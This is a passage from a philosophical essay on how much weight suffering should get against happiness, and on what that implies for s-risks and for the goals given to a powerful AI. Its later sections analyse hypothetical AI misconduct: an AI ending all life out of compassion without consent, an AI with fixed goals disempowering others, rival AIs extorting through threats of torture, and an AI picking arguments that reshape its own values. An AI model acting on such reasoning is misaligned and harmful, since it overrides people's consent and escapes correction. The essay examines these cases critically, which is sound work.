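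Selection effects make this testimony harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people start reading about population ethics, half upside-focused and half suffering-focused. If 40 of the first group keep reading and only 20 of the second do, two thirds of those who have thought hard about the subject will be upside-focused, even if nobody changed their mind. Gloor was describing people who change their views, which this example leaves out, but an impression formed from those who remain in the discussion could easily overstate the effect of reflection.

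Selection can favour suffering-focused views too. An organisation devoted to reducing suffering will employ many people who have thought about ethics for years and still give suffering priority. If some of them treat any change in their values as drift, their steadiness isn't good evidence that the view survives open-minded reflection. Vinding's move from classical utilitarianism to a suffering-focused view is better evidence that reflection can lead there, but it is a single case. A more informative study would assign people at random to a long course of reading and discussion, and compare their exchange rates between happiness and suffering before and afterwards.

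### When wishes conflict

Yudkowsky anticipated conflict in 2004 and said that coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote". A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. A person's wish would count for less if her extrapolation could go several ways, contradicted itself, or would be hard for her present self to understand.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

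This caution seems to let a minority veto extreme suffering. If a tenth of humanity would be horrified by a future containing billions of tortured minds, and few others strongly wanted it, the objectors should be able to prevent it.

Yudkowsky weakened this protection two days later, in a passage he left in the final text. He worried that such rules would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, and he now treated them as features of a world people might choose to live in, instead of requirements on the process that makes the choice. He also accepted that a majority might vote to allow the torture of newly created minds.

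Even the original rules would help less if the objectors had a lexical threshold. They might object to every future in which humanity spreads through space, because each carries some risk of agony. Forbidding such an enormous range of futures would require much more agreement, and other people might object just as strongly to leaving space empty.

The AI's inaction might not prevent suffering either. If people's wishes about creating minds didn't cohere, the AI would not intervene, and people could go on creating minds that suffer. The AI would stop them only if there were enough agreement that it should.

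In his later account, Yudkowsky does suggest that a small minority strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since most people would gain little from it once they had superintelligent help. The protection depends on the majority not caring much. Yudkowsky therefore considers a case in which 90% of idealised people want to create artificial people and hurt them, and value this so much that the minority can't outbid them. He proposes a check:

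1. Extrapolate everyone's wishes, then extrapolate separately the wishes of those who contributed to the project.
2. Let the contributors' extrapolation accept or reject the general result, without amending it.
3. If it rejects the result, extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if they had unchecked power.
4. Let the contributors' extrapolation vote again. If it still says no, the AI shuts down safely.

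This comes closer to a real veto, because the contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. But they would apply their own idealised values, so if they had settled on an exchange rate of 1, they might approve a future in which a trillion people are happy and a million are tortured.

### Does the method fix the result?

Tomasik, in *CEV*, objects that the people who design an extrapolation of human values insert their own values when they choose whose wishes to include. They could include only living humans, or add the dead, people who might have been born, animals or even minds that want to maximise suffering. They could also extrapolate those wishes in astronomically many ways, which could lead to very different results.

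The method of combining people's values could matter just as much, because the same values can make a future good under one method and bad under another. Suppose five people's idealised exchange rates are 1, 1, 3, 20 and 1,000, and a proposed future contains 5 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. The median rate is 3, which makes the future worth 5 − 3 = +2. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five rates multiplied together, is about 9 and gives −4. The ordinary average is 205 and gives −200.

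Tomasik thought humanity's extrapolated values might turn out badly even if everyone reflected. His examples were people who want to spread life regardless of suffering and people who want members of other religions to be tortured forever. He hoped that better information would change some of these wishes, but noted that people think long and hard about abortion and still disagree. He thought a future guided by CEV might be worse than one in which an AI made paperclips, because the paperclip future might contain far less suffering.

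A commenter answered that CEV isn't completely arbitrary, since it rules out many possible values even if several choices remain open. The commenter also warned that excluding people with abhorrent values would encourage groups to race to build their own AI first. These replies support including everyone as a fair compromise, but they don't show that the compromise would give suffering any particular weight. Tomasik cares much more about suffering than happiness, and another commenter thought this was the part of his values that most people were least likely to come to share.

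In an update from 2013–2014, Tomasik wrote that he had become more sympathetic to at least the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems. He remained apprehensive about CEV's conclusions, but thought that "the best should not be the enemy of the good". He had become more willing to cooperate with people who disagreed with him, but this doesn't mean he expected them to adopt his view.

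### People who want others to suffer

A bargain needs a baseline, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Yudkowsky had suggested combining conflicting values through Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, whose baseline originally gave each participant a random chance of becoming dictator. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's warning that this baseline could be disastrous if a few people want others to suffer.

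Suppose that 1% of people genuinely want to create Hell for everyone else, and the other 99% all want Heaven. To the majority, Heaven is worth +1, Hell is worth −100, and an empty future is worth 0. If nobody strikes a bargain, the majority can expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

An empty future would be slightly better for them than that, so they would accept a deal in which the 1% took every resource in the universe, provided the 1% used none of those resources to create Hell.

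The problem gets worse if people give suffering more weight. If Hell is *r* times as bad as Heaven is good, the majority is in this position whenever the share of people who want Hell is above 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). At *r* = 100, the cutoff is about 1%. If reflection made people weigh suffering ten times as heavily, *r* would be 1,000 and about one person in a thousand would be enough. With a lexical threshold, any share above zero would be enough, so the people most determined to prevent suffering could be the easiest to exploit.

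Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. Another possible remedy is to give each person a say over which wishes about her may count. That would protect people who exist when the process begins, but it wouldn't by itself protect minds created later.

### Averaging across theories

Someone who doesn't know which theory she would accept on reflection could average the theories, weighting each by her confidence in it. The same calculation could combine the views of a divided population. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the calculation with three utilitarian theories, two of which use bounded value. Each theory has a weight of one third in this table, and the final column is their average.

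| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

Only one theory treats the worst future as far worse than the best is good, yet it almost entirely determines the average. If *p* is the chance of the worst future and the best happens otherwise, the gamble is worth no more than extinction when

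(1 − *p*) × 1 = *p* × 3,334

This gives *p* = 1 ÷ 3,335, or about 0.03%. Someone two-thirds confident in theories that treat the best and worst futures symmetrically would still give overwhelming priority to avoiding the worst.

But the figures depend on an unstated assumption about how to compare units across theories. Each theory fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, much as a temperature scale does, but not how large its units are compared with another theory's. The table gives the gap between extinction and the best future the same size in all three theories. One could instead equalise the gap between extinction and the worst future, by dividing every figure in the third theory by 10,000.

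MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider matching the theories in pairs. The unbounded theory and the one bounded only above both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad, so perhaps they agree on how bad the worst future is. The two bounded theories may agree on how good the best future is. On the figures above, these methods give very different answers:

| What the theories agree on | Average for the best future | Average for the worst future | Chance of the worst that cancels the best |
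|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 1 | −3,334 | 0.03% |
| Extinction to worst | 0.67 | −1 | 40% |
| Matching in pairs | 3,334 | −6,667 | 33% |

The difference between 0.03% and 40% comes entirely from how the scales are matched. MacAskill and Moorhouse think fixing the scales by the best or worst possible future is implausible, because these depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe was vastly larger than people had thought. With the scales fixed this way, that discovery would have cut the unbounded theory's influence on ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. MacAskill and Moorhouse find two other methods more plausible, though they don't claim to have settled the question: matching in pairs, and a statistical method that equalises how much each theory's values vary across a fixed range of outcomes.

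In draft work, MacAskill estimates that uncertainty between moral theories should lead people to weigh bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as heavily as goods such as happiness. That would give preventing suffering substantial priority, but far from absolute priority. The ratio is also higher than the one of about 1.5 implied by the survey that held intensity equal. Averaging across moral theories can therefore move someone towards a suffering-focused view even if she thinks a symmetric theory is the most likely to be right.

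### Trading instead of averaging

Moral trade, a term the essay takes from Ord, does not require a common scale. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie not littering. Each thinks the world is better for it, and neither has to compare the value of recycling with that of clean streets.

A similar deal is possible between people who disagree about suffering. Suppose one group weighs happiness and suffering equally and plans a civilisation with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. A second group cares only about preventing suffering and would leave its own galaxies empty. It offers to hand over those galaxies if the first group takes precautions against suffering everywhere. The precautions reduce happiness in the planned civilisation to 950 units and suffering to 1, and the extra galaxies add 100 units of happiness and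 0.1 of suffering.

The first group's total rises from 1,000 − 10 = 990 to 1,050 − 1.1 = 1,048.9. For the second group, suffering falls from 10 units to 1.1. Both groups prefer the deal to what they had planned. People with a lexical threshold could also accept it if the precautions reduced the suffering above their threshold, since they need only rank the two outcomes. Their view is hard to include in an average because no finite number represents it.

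MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trades could produce enormous gains, especially if superintelligent AI made contracts reliable and easy to arrange. They are less hopeful when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. By this reasoning, people who want to fill the universe with happiness may bargain more easily with people who want to prevent suffering than with people who have a different idea of happiness.

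The suffering-focused group still needs something to offer, so in a trade between actual people its influence depends on what it owns. An AI that bargained for everyone according to their extrapolated wishes could give each person an equal initial share, so that a poor minority with strong objections could still get a good deal. The minds that would suffer would have no share unless the designers gave them one.

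Equal shares would also bring back Cederborg's problem. A group that wanted to torture others would control part of the universe and could demand concessions for keeping it free of torture. The designers could forbid anyone to use their share that way, but that would build a rule against torture into the process from the start, which is the kind of addition Yudkowsky refused to make.

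## What does the answer imply for risks of astronomical suffering?

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth. On almost every moral view, including one that weighs suffering and happiness equally, such an outcome would be terrible, so people would want to avoid it whatever they concluded on reflection. But they could disagree about how much happiness to risk to avoid it.

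Suppose a policy makes a galaxy of misery one percentage point less likely, but also makes a galaxy of equally intense happiness less likely. In both cases the galaxy would be empty instead. Someone with an exchange rate k of 1 should accept the policy if it lowers the chance of happiness by less than one percentage point. At k = 10, she should accept a reduction of up to ten points. If she has a lexical threshold and the misery passes it, she should accept any reduction.

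### Five possible futures

Lukas Gloor, in an analysis he last updated in 2021, compares several futures that all last equally long:

- **Business as usual:** Earth remains the only known place with suffering, and poverty, illness and factory farming continue.
- **Astronomical suffering:** A vast population spreads through space. Nine in ten of its members suffer moderately, the rest suffer severely, and there is little or no happiness.
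- **Small paradise:** Everyone is always happy and nobody suffers, but life stays on Earth.
- **Astronomical paradise:** The same happiness extends across many galaxies.
- **Flawed paradise:** This is close to the astronomical paradise, except that about 1% of lives are constant misery.

The table gives these futures invented amounts of happiness and suffering. One unit is the happiness of the small paradise, and the futures in space have a million times as many inhabitants.

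| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −100,000,000 |
| Business as usual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −49.5 |
| Small paradise | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Flawed paradise | 990,000 | 10,000 | +980,000 | −10,000 |
| Astronomical paradise | 1,000,000 | 0 | +1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |

Gloor pays more attention to how much the futures differ in value than to how they rank. On upside-focused views, by far the largest gap is between the small paradise and the astronomical one, and the flawed paradise ranks close to the top. On downside-focused views, which in practice put most weight on avoiding very bad futures, the largest gap is between astronomical suffering and everything else.

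At k = 1, the two gaps in the table are the same size, so a symmetrist's priorities depend on which extreme future she thinks is more likely and easier to influence.

Someone who cares only about suffering would rank the two perfect paradises equally. She might prefer the small one in practice, because spreading through space could go wrong. She also has little reason to work on creating paradise. If business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% chance, turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.05 expected units of suffering, while cutting the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9% would prevent 10,000.

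### When one percent are miserable

People are most likely to disagree about futures like the flawed paradise, because they contain an enormous amount of both happiness and suffering. Let each happy inhabitant have a welfare of +1 and each miserable one −m. The value of every hundred inhabitants is then

V = 99 − km

so the future is better than an empty one only if k times m is below 99. In the last row, the lexical threshold lies at m = 5, and below it suffering and happiness count equally.

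| View | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | +98 | +89 | −1 |
| k = 1.5 | +97.5 | +84 | −51 |
| k = 10 | +89 | −1 | −901 |
| k = 100 | −1 | −901 | −9,901 |
| Lexical threshold | +98 | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing |

Giving suffering moderate priority makes fairly little difference here. If the flawed paradise's misery is only as intense as its happiness, it is good overall at k = 1.5, the rate from the equal-intensity survey, and even at k = 10, the top of MacAskill's range. Gloor similarly thinks a view is clearly downside-focused only if it counts extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as the best happiness.

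The intensity of the misery matters just as much. If m were 100, even someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally would prefer an empty universe. But engineers might make the happy majority far happier than anyone is today, while the miserable minority suffered no more than people can now. Then m could be 0.1, and the future would be good at any k below 990.

More generally, a future in which a share p of the inhabitants are miserable is good overall if p is below 1 ÷ (1 + km). If km is 1,000, about one miserable inhabitant in a thousand is enough to make the future bad overall.

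On all these views, it would be better to prevent the misery and keep the happiness. Gloor therefore recommends solving such problems in ways that leave the rest of a good future intact. The views conflict only when the misery can't be prevented without losing the happiness too, and people have to choose between the flawed paradise and nothing.

### Suffering as a by-product

An AI could cause astronomical suffering as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so Gloor expects an AI with such a goal to spread through space. It might then build robot workers or software components that can suffer, or run simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain suffering animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* compares this to slavery, where slaveholders mostly wanted labour and gave little moral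 consideration to the people they forced to work. The danger from software depends on whether computers can support minds that feel anything, which philosophers dispute.

An AI that followed idealised human values would prevent much of this suffering, because it would count the suffering as bad. Gloor expects an AI with compassionate goals to run fewer or less detailed simulations, and to accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier.

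An AI that weighed suffering and happiness equally (k = 1) would still allow some of the suffering. It would run a simulation that caused 10 units of suffering but produced knowledge worth 15 units of happiness, unless it could get the knowledge another way. At k = 2, where suffering counts double, the total would be 15 − 20 = −5, so the AI would not run it.

Human values could also add suffering that an indifferent AI would have no reason to create. Many people value wild nature, and they might want to fill other planets with animals that starve, fall ill and eat one another. A symmetrist would accept this if she thought the animals' happiness outweighed their suffering. People might also fail to care about some minds at all, such as simple digital minds resembling insects, in which case even giving suffering much more weight than happiness wouldn't protect those minds.

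### Threats and cruelty

A rival AI could extort resources from an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to create billions of tortured minds. The threat would not work on an AI that only wanted paperclips.

If a rival threatens to create 10 units of suffering, an AI with k = 1, which weighs suffering and happiness equally, would give up resources worth up to 10 units of happiness to prevent it. At k = 10 it would give up as much as 100 units' worth, and with a lexical threshold it might give up everything. So the more priority idealised values gave to suffering, the more a rival could gain by threatening it, which also makes Cederborg's bargaining problem worse. Rivals would gain less by threatening an AI with k = 1, but that AI would let the suffering happen if preventing it meant losing more than 10 units of happiness. Under either answer, the danger remains unless the AI can convince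 its rivals that threats won't work.

Discussing this problem in 2017, Christiano guessed that mature civilisations that hate suffering reduce s-risks on balance. He thought immature ones provide much of the incentive for threats but have almost no influence. A more pessimistic comment in the same discussion claimed that almost all s-risks exist because some civilisations hate suffering, so the civilisation we would become on reflection might be no better than a random one. This disagreement is about strategy, and learning the correct value of k wouldn't resolve it.

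Researchers have since looked for ways to make such conflicts less destructive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes work on getting AIs to use "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how the parties handle a conflict that make none of them worse off.

Some agents might value others' suffering for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how traits such as spite, sadism and a desire to punish emerge in language models. People have some of these traits too. Many believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and the centre's guide suggests this belief could last into the distant future. An AI built on extrapolated volition would reject such punishment only if people would reject it on reflection. Someone could give innocent people's happiness and suffering equal weight, or give their suffering priority,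 and still want the guilty to suffer.

### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to the intended ones but wrong in a way that produces very bad results. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a harmless example from 2019, when OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible. A similar bug could make an AI whose goals refer to suffering maximise it, whereas an AI that is indifferent to suffering is unlikely to start doing so by mistake.

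Less obvious errors could also be disastrous. Gloor imagines an AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible without fully understanding happiness. It could create a vast number of minds in conditions that made some of them miserable.

An AI that followed idealised values would not be a near miss, so those values can't prevent s-risks from near misses once the error has been made. But we can use them to decide how much risk to take in trying to build such an AI. In this invented example, the paradise contains as much happiness as the near miss contains suffering, and every other outcome is worth zero.

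| Project | Chance of paradise | Chance of a near miss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 60% | 1% | 0.60 − 0.01k |
| Cautious | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 − 0.001k |

The ambitious project is better when k is below about 11, so a symmetrist should choose it, while someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight of happiness should choose the cautious project. With a lexical threshold, the cautious project would be better even if its chance of paradise were 1%.

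This makes work on aligning AI with human values difficult to judge from a suffering-focused point of view. It could prevent the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause, but an attempt that almost succeeded could do more harm than one that failed completely. Gloor considers such work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they try hard to avoid them. In its guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk also doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

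### How likely are the worst futures?

The published figures are personal estimates, and they differ in what they measure. Gloor estimated in 2021 that humanity or its successors are about 40 times less likely to create a near-ideal future in space than to settle it in any way that produces much less happiness. His own reasoning suggested a ratio of about 100, but he lowered it because other people are more optimistic. He might raise his estimate of the chance of some kind of utopia, given that space is settled, to 10% if he saw signs of progress such as many countries banning factory farming.

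This doesn't mean that hell is 40 times as likely as heaven. Gloor thinks futures as bad as his astronomical suffering scenario are also very rare, and that most bad futures would contain some happiness. Whether settling space is good on balance depends on the average quality of the 40 less happy futures for every near-ideal one. Suppose the near-ideal future is worth 1, and each of the others contains 0.10 units of happiness and 0.05 of suffering. The total is

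1 + 40 × (0.10 − 0.05k) = 5 − 2k

which is positive when k is below 2.5. Under these assumptions, even a mild priority for suffering would reverse the verdict.

In 2017, Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential), and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On these figures, an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as an existential catastrophe to deserve more effort. If the amount of suffering at stake equalled the amount of happiness in a good future, only people with a k above 1,000 would give s-risks priority.

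He was replying to a suggestion that s-risks might be a million times worse, and agreed that anyone who believed this should be mainly concerned with them. He also thought it was worth some effort to understand s-risks better, even for people who weigh pleasure and suffering in a more ordinary way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks, agrees that the worst ones seem much less likely than human extinction. But it argues that so few people work on them that a little extra effort could achieve a lot. Christiano's factor of 10 could therefore be too high or too low, and the factor of 100 rests on his judgement about scenarios that have never happened.

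### Would human survival make things worse?

If humanity died out, it could no longer cause suffering or happiness across the galaxy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation. They expect our descendants to have better conditions for moral reflection and to act mostly on values we would endorse. They also argue that survival could be good even on suffering-focused views, because other civilisations might settle space in our absence and treat its inhabitants worse than we would, and because humans might rescue suffering creatures elsewhere.

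Anthony DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the case isn't robust. Part of his reply concerns values. On a symmetric view, Gustaf Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion follows:

1. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each, and no suffering at all, have a total of one trillion.
2. A hundred billion people in torment at −100 have a total of minus ten trillion.
3. Adding twelve trillion people at +1, whose lives are barely worth living, brings the total for this second world to plus two trillion.
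4. The world with a hundred billion people in torment is therefore better than the world with no suffering.

DiGiovanni finds this much harder to accept than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, in which nobody need be miserable. He worries that the average future could resemble a milder version of the second world. He recognises that a higher exchange rate doesn't avoid the problem. At k = 10, more than 101 trillion people at +1 would still make the world with torment better. He therefore favours stronger views, on which some suffering can't be outweighed, but these face the sequence argument and the objections about risk.

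DiGiovanni's empirical argument is aimed at people who already think human settlement of space would be bad. They might still want humanity to survive if the alternative were worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the chance that others would settle space if humans died out at 30%. On that estimate, survival is the lesser evil only if the others' settlement would be more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as bad as ours. DiGiovanni sees little evidence that it would be, since humans are the only technological species we know of.

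Whether rescues would relieve more suffering than humans cause also depends on what future agents value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that these agents would spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims we would endorse as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is 10 at most, because the values that spread most successfully will tend to favour creating more life, with suffering as a side effect. If the rest of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's calculation is right, a ratio of 10 would mean that humans cause more suffering than they relieve. Neither ratio is based on data, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz did not present their estimate as robust.

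Very small probabilities can easily dominate these calculations. For example, human survival could reduce wild animal suffering on Earth. But a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth would add, in expectation, one Earth's worth of that suffering. A slightly different guess about either number would change the conclusion.

Gloor and DiGiovanni reject trying to make extinction more likely. They think people who care about suffering should cooperate with those who want humanity to survive, and DiGiovanni adds that such attempts could cause other catastrophes and discredit the cause. They prefer work that would make the future better if humanity survives.

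Someone unsure how to weigh suffering might still want to protect humanity first and leave the question to later generations. If those generations decided that preventing suffering had priority, they could leave space empty or settle it very carefully. Gloor objects that this protects people only in futures where thoughtful and compassionate people are in control, which is where s-risks are least likely. Suppose the future contains 100 expected units of suffering, of which 98 would come from careless developers, wars and AIs with the wrong goals. Even if everyone else reflected perfectly and gave absolute priority to preventing suffering, they could avert only the other two units.

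## What does the answer imply for the goals given to an AI?

Designers of a very powerful AI may have to choose its goals before anyone knows how people would weigh suffering on reflection. They could set an exchange rate between suffering and happiness themselves, or leave the AI to work out people's idealised values, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They could also combine the second option with a fixed limit on extreme suffering, which would apply whatever the idealised values turned out to be.

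An invented example shows how bad a wrong guess would be under each design. Suppose an AI can carry out one of two projects, or neither. The large project would produce 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, some of it extreme. The careful project would produce 800 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, none of it extreme. The table shows the AI's choice, assuming for now that it extrapolates correctly.

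| What people would conclude | k = 1 written in | k = 100 written in | Idealised values | Idealised values with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Large | Neither | Large | Careful |
| k = 30 | Large | Neither | Careful | Careful |
| Lexical threshold | Large | Neither | Careful | Careful |
| k = 100 | Large | Neither | Neither | Neither |

If people would end up weighing suffering and happiness equally, fixing k at 100 in the AI's goals loses them a project worth 980 units. With the limit, they lose only 190 units, the difference between the two projects. If they would end up with a lexical threshold, fixing k at 1 causes suffering that they would not have accepted for any amount of happiness.

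Leaving everything to idealised values looks perfect here only because the extrapolation works. An AI that wrongly concluded that k is 1 would choose the large project in every row. With the limit, it would choose the careful one. The limit therefore protects against bad extrapolation, but people who weigh suffering and happiness equally lose out. They would lose far more if there were no careful project to fall back on.

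### Writing in an exchange rate

A fixed rate for weighing suffering against happiness is easy to state and inspect, but anyone who favours a different rate would object to it. Yudkowsky would object to any rate, because he thinks programmers should not settle such questions for everyone else.

Designers who give suffering a high weight out of caution could give the AI a reason to kill people. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (k = 3), a life with 60 units of happiness and 25 of suffering still to come is worth −15, so an AI that only added up value would count ending it painlessly as a gain.

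Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues more generally that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every outcome by a single formula. Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six conclusions that most people find very hard to believe. They include the Repugnant Conclusion, a version of the Sadistic Conclusion, and Extreme Priority, the claim that no number of excellent lives could make up for one person's welfare falling from just above zero to just below it. An AI that gave absolute priority to keeping everyone's welfare above zero would have to accept Extreme Priority.

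Training an AI on people's judgements doesn't avoid the problem, as Eckersley points out. If the AI ends up with a complete ranking, that ranking will still imply one of the six conclusions, even if nobody notices. The same would be true if the AI derived a complete ranking from people's idealised values.

He would rather have the AI remain uncertain. It might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another, and it could act on the option most likely to be best only if that option led the next by some margin, and otherwise ask a human. When *n* judgements form a circle, at least one must be false. Their chances of being false therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a 1 ÷ *n* or greater chance of being false.

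This works well for short circles. With three judgements, the AI has to be at least a third doubtful about one of them, which could be enough to make it ask for help. But the argument that leads from agony to pinpricks makes a very long circle. Imagine that each stage of it comes with the same enormous number of happy years for other people:

1. An empty world is better than the happy years with one person in agony.
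2. The happy years with one person in agony are better than the happy years with ten people in slightly milder pain, and so on for 99 steps.
3. The happy years with a vast number of pinpricks are better than an empty world.

The AI could be 99% confident in each of these 101 judgements. Unless the required margin was extremely wide, it would never ask for help. It could go round the circle forever, exchanging each outcome for one it was almost certain was better.

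Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful AI with a fixed, open-ended goal would nearly always try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. He thinks an AI unsure of its goals would have less reason to do this, unless the others threatened a wide range of possible goals. If he is right, building a fixed exchange rate between suffering and happiness into an AI is dangerous even if the rate is correct. But he offers no proof, and an AI 99% sure of its exchange rate might behave much like one that was certain.

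### An AI that ends life out of compassion

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a benevolent superintelligence that concludes from human compassion that no sentient life should exist. This AI has made no technical error and bears nobody any ill will. To get from compassion to an empty world, it needs something like the following premises:

1. Compassion is the human value that should decide whether sentient life continues.
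2. The suffering in sentient lives outweighs whatever is good in them.
3. The AI can't improve those lives enough to change this.
4. People's wish to go on living is a bias, so it doesn't count against the conclusion.
5. The AI may act on the conclusion without people's consent.

Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally can accept that compassion matters and still reject the claim that suffering outweighs the good. For her, the claim is true only if lives contain more suffering than happiness. That may be so for many wild animals, but a superintelligence could presumably change it, and she would see far more value in a universe full of happy beings than in an empty one.

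The claim that the AI can't improve lives enough is doubtful on many suffering-focused views too. If the AI could reduce the 25 units of suffering in the life above to 5, that life would be worth 60 − 15 = +45 at k = 3. It would be worse than nothing only if k were above 12. A tranquilist, who sees no positive value in happiness, would have no reason to prefer an empty world to one in which nobody ever suffered, unless she thought some suffering might always return. Anyone who gives absolute priority to avoiding even the smallest chance of agony would also have a reason to prefer an empty world, since nothing else brings that chance to zero.

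Weighing suffering and happiness equally still doesn't guarantee that the people alive today would survive. An AI that maximised happiness minus suffering might replace them with beings that were happier or needed fewer resources. Rules about consent protect people both from this AI and from one that gives priority to preventing suffering, and they don't depend on how much weight suffering gets.

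An AI built on CEV would start from everything people would want, and compassion is only part of that. It would end all life only if people's idealised wishes agreed on doing so. If they did, many people would presumably still want to stop the AI, but those who believe that idealised values determine what is right for each person would find it hard to explain what had gone wrong.

### Values that evolution may have distorted

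The premise that the wish to live is a bias is a debunking argument. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) argue that AI designers have to deal with such arguments whatever they want the AI to follow. If it follows moral truth, a sound debunking argument may rule out some candidates for that truth. If it follows people's preferences, people may want it to take the origins of those preferences into account. If it follows idealised preferences, the arguments may change what people would prefer under idealisation. Dale and Saad don't conclude that designers should discard every value that evolution shaped. Doing so would leave no values with which to choose replacements.

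These arguments could affect an AI's goals even if they are unsound. Suppose a designer is 60% confident in a symmetric view and 40% confident in a lexical threshold. She then reads an argument that evolution made people exaggerate the value of staying alive, and her confidence in the symmetric view falls to 45%. If she follows whichever theory she finds most credible, she now switches to the lexical threshold, and the AI's goals change completely. If she gives each theory some weight, the goals change less, but she has to find a common scale for the two theories.

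Hiding the arguments from the AI probably wouldn't work. Dale and Saad expect a capable AI to find them or work them out for itself. If it discovered that its designers had suppressed them, it might infer that the arguments were good reasons to change its values. Training the AI to accept every such argument would be worse, because anyone could then change its goals with a clever enough story about evolution.

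An AI with some freedom over what it reads might also pick the arguments that lead to values it would find easier to satisfy. This is a particular danger with suffering, because there are debunking arguments on both sides. An argument that discredits our horror of pain could make the AI too willing to accept agony in exchange for happiness, while one that discredits our love of life could lead it towards an empty world.

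Dale and Saad therefore want an AI to err on the side of changing its values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They compare civilisation to a child, who can recover from many mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys her future. This is a good reason for caution about emptying the world. But it serves animals on factory farms less well, since an AI that is slow to change its values would also be slow to drop people's present indifference to them.

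One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks and let it act only when most or all of them agree. In one proposed test, the members would receive fake evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would fail the test only if every member voted to kill.

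Dale and Saad acknowledge that the method suits only decisions in which acting is riskier than waiting. Members who disagree about suffering will often disagree about which is riskier. If decisions require unanimity, a member that prefers empty space can block the settling of a galaxy, and a member that cares nothing for animals can block their rescue.

### Extrapolating every sentient being

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of people alive today, so animals and digital minds would count only as far as those people would care about them. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes Sentientist CEV, which would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. It would work roughly as follows:

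1. The AI builds a detailed model of each mind, including the minds of animals such as squirrels.
2. It works out what each mind would want with more knowledge and better reasoning. It changes only the models, so no actual squirrel becomes a philosopher.
3. It acts on the wishes that cohere.
4. If its actions bring new minds into existence, it adds their wishes and decides again.

The AI can't count in advance the wishes of everyone who will exist after it acts, because it could then make its task easy by creating vast numbers of minds with simple wishes. Moret avoids this by letting only existing beings decide which minds to create. They make that decision knowing that the new minds will then have a say.

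Defenders of ordinary CEV reply that idealised humans would protect animals if animals deserved it. Moret answers that the same could be said for extrapolating only the values of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. She might turn out to care about everyone equally, but nobody else would want to rely on that. He thinks the risk is even greater for animals, given how people treat them on factory farms.

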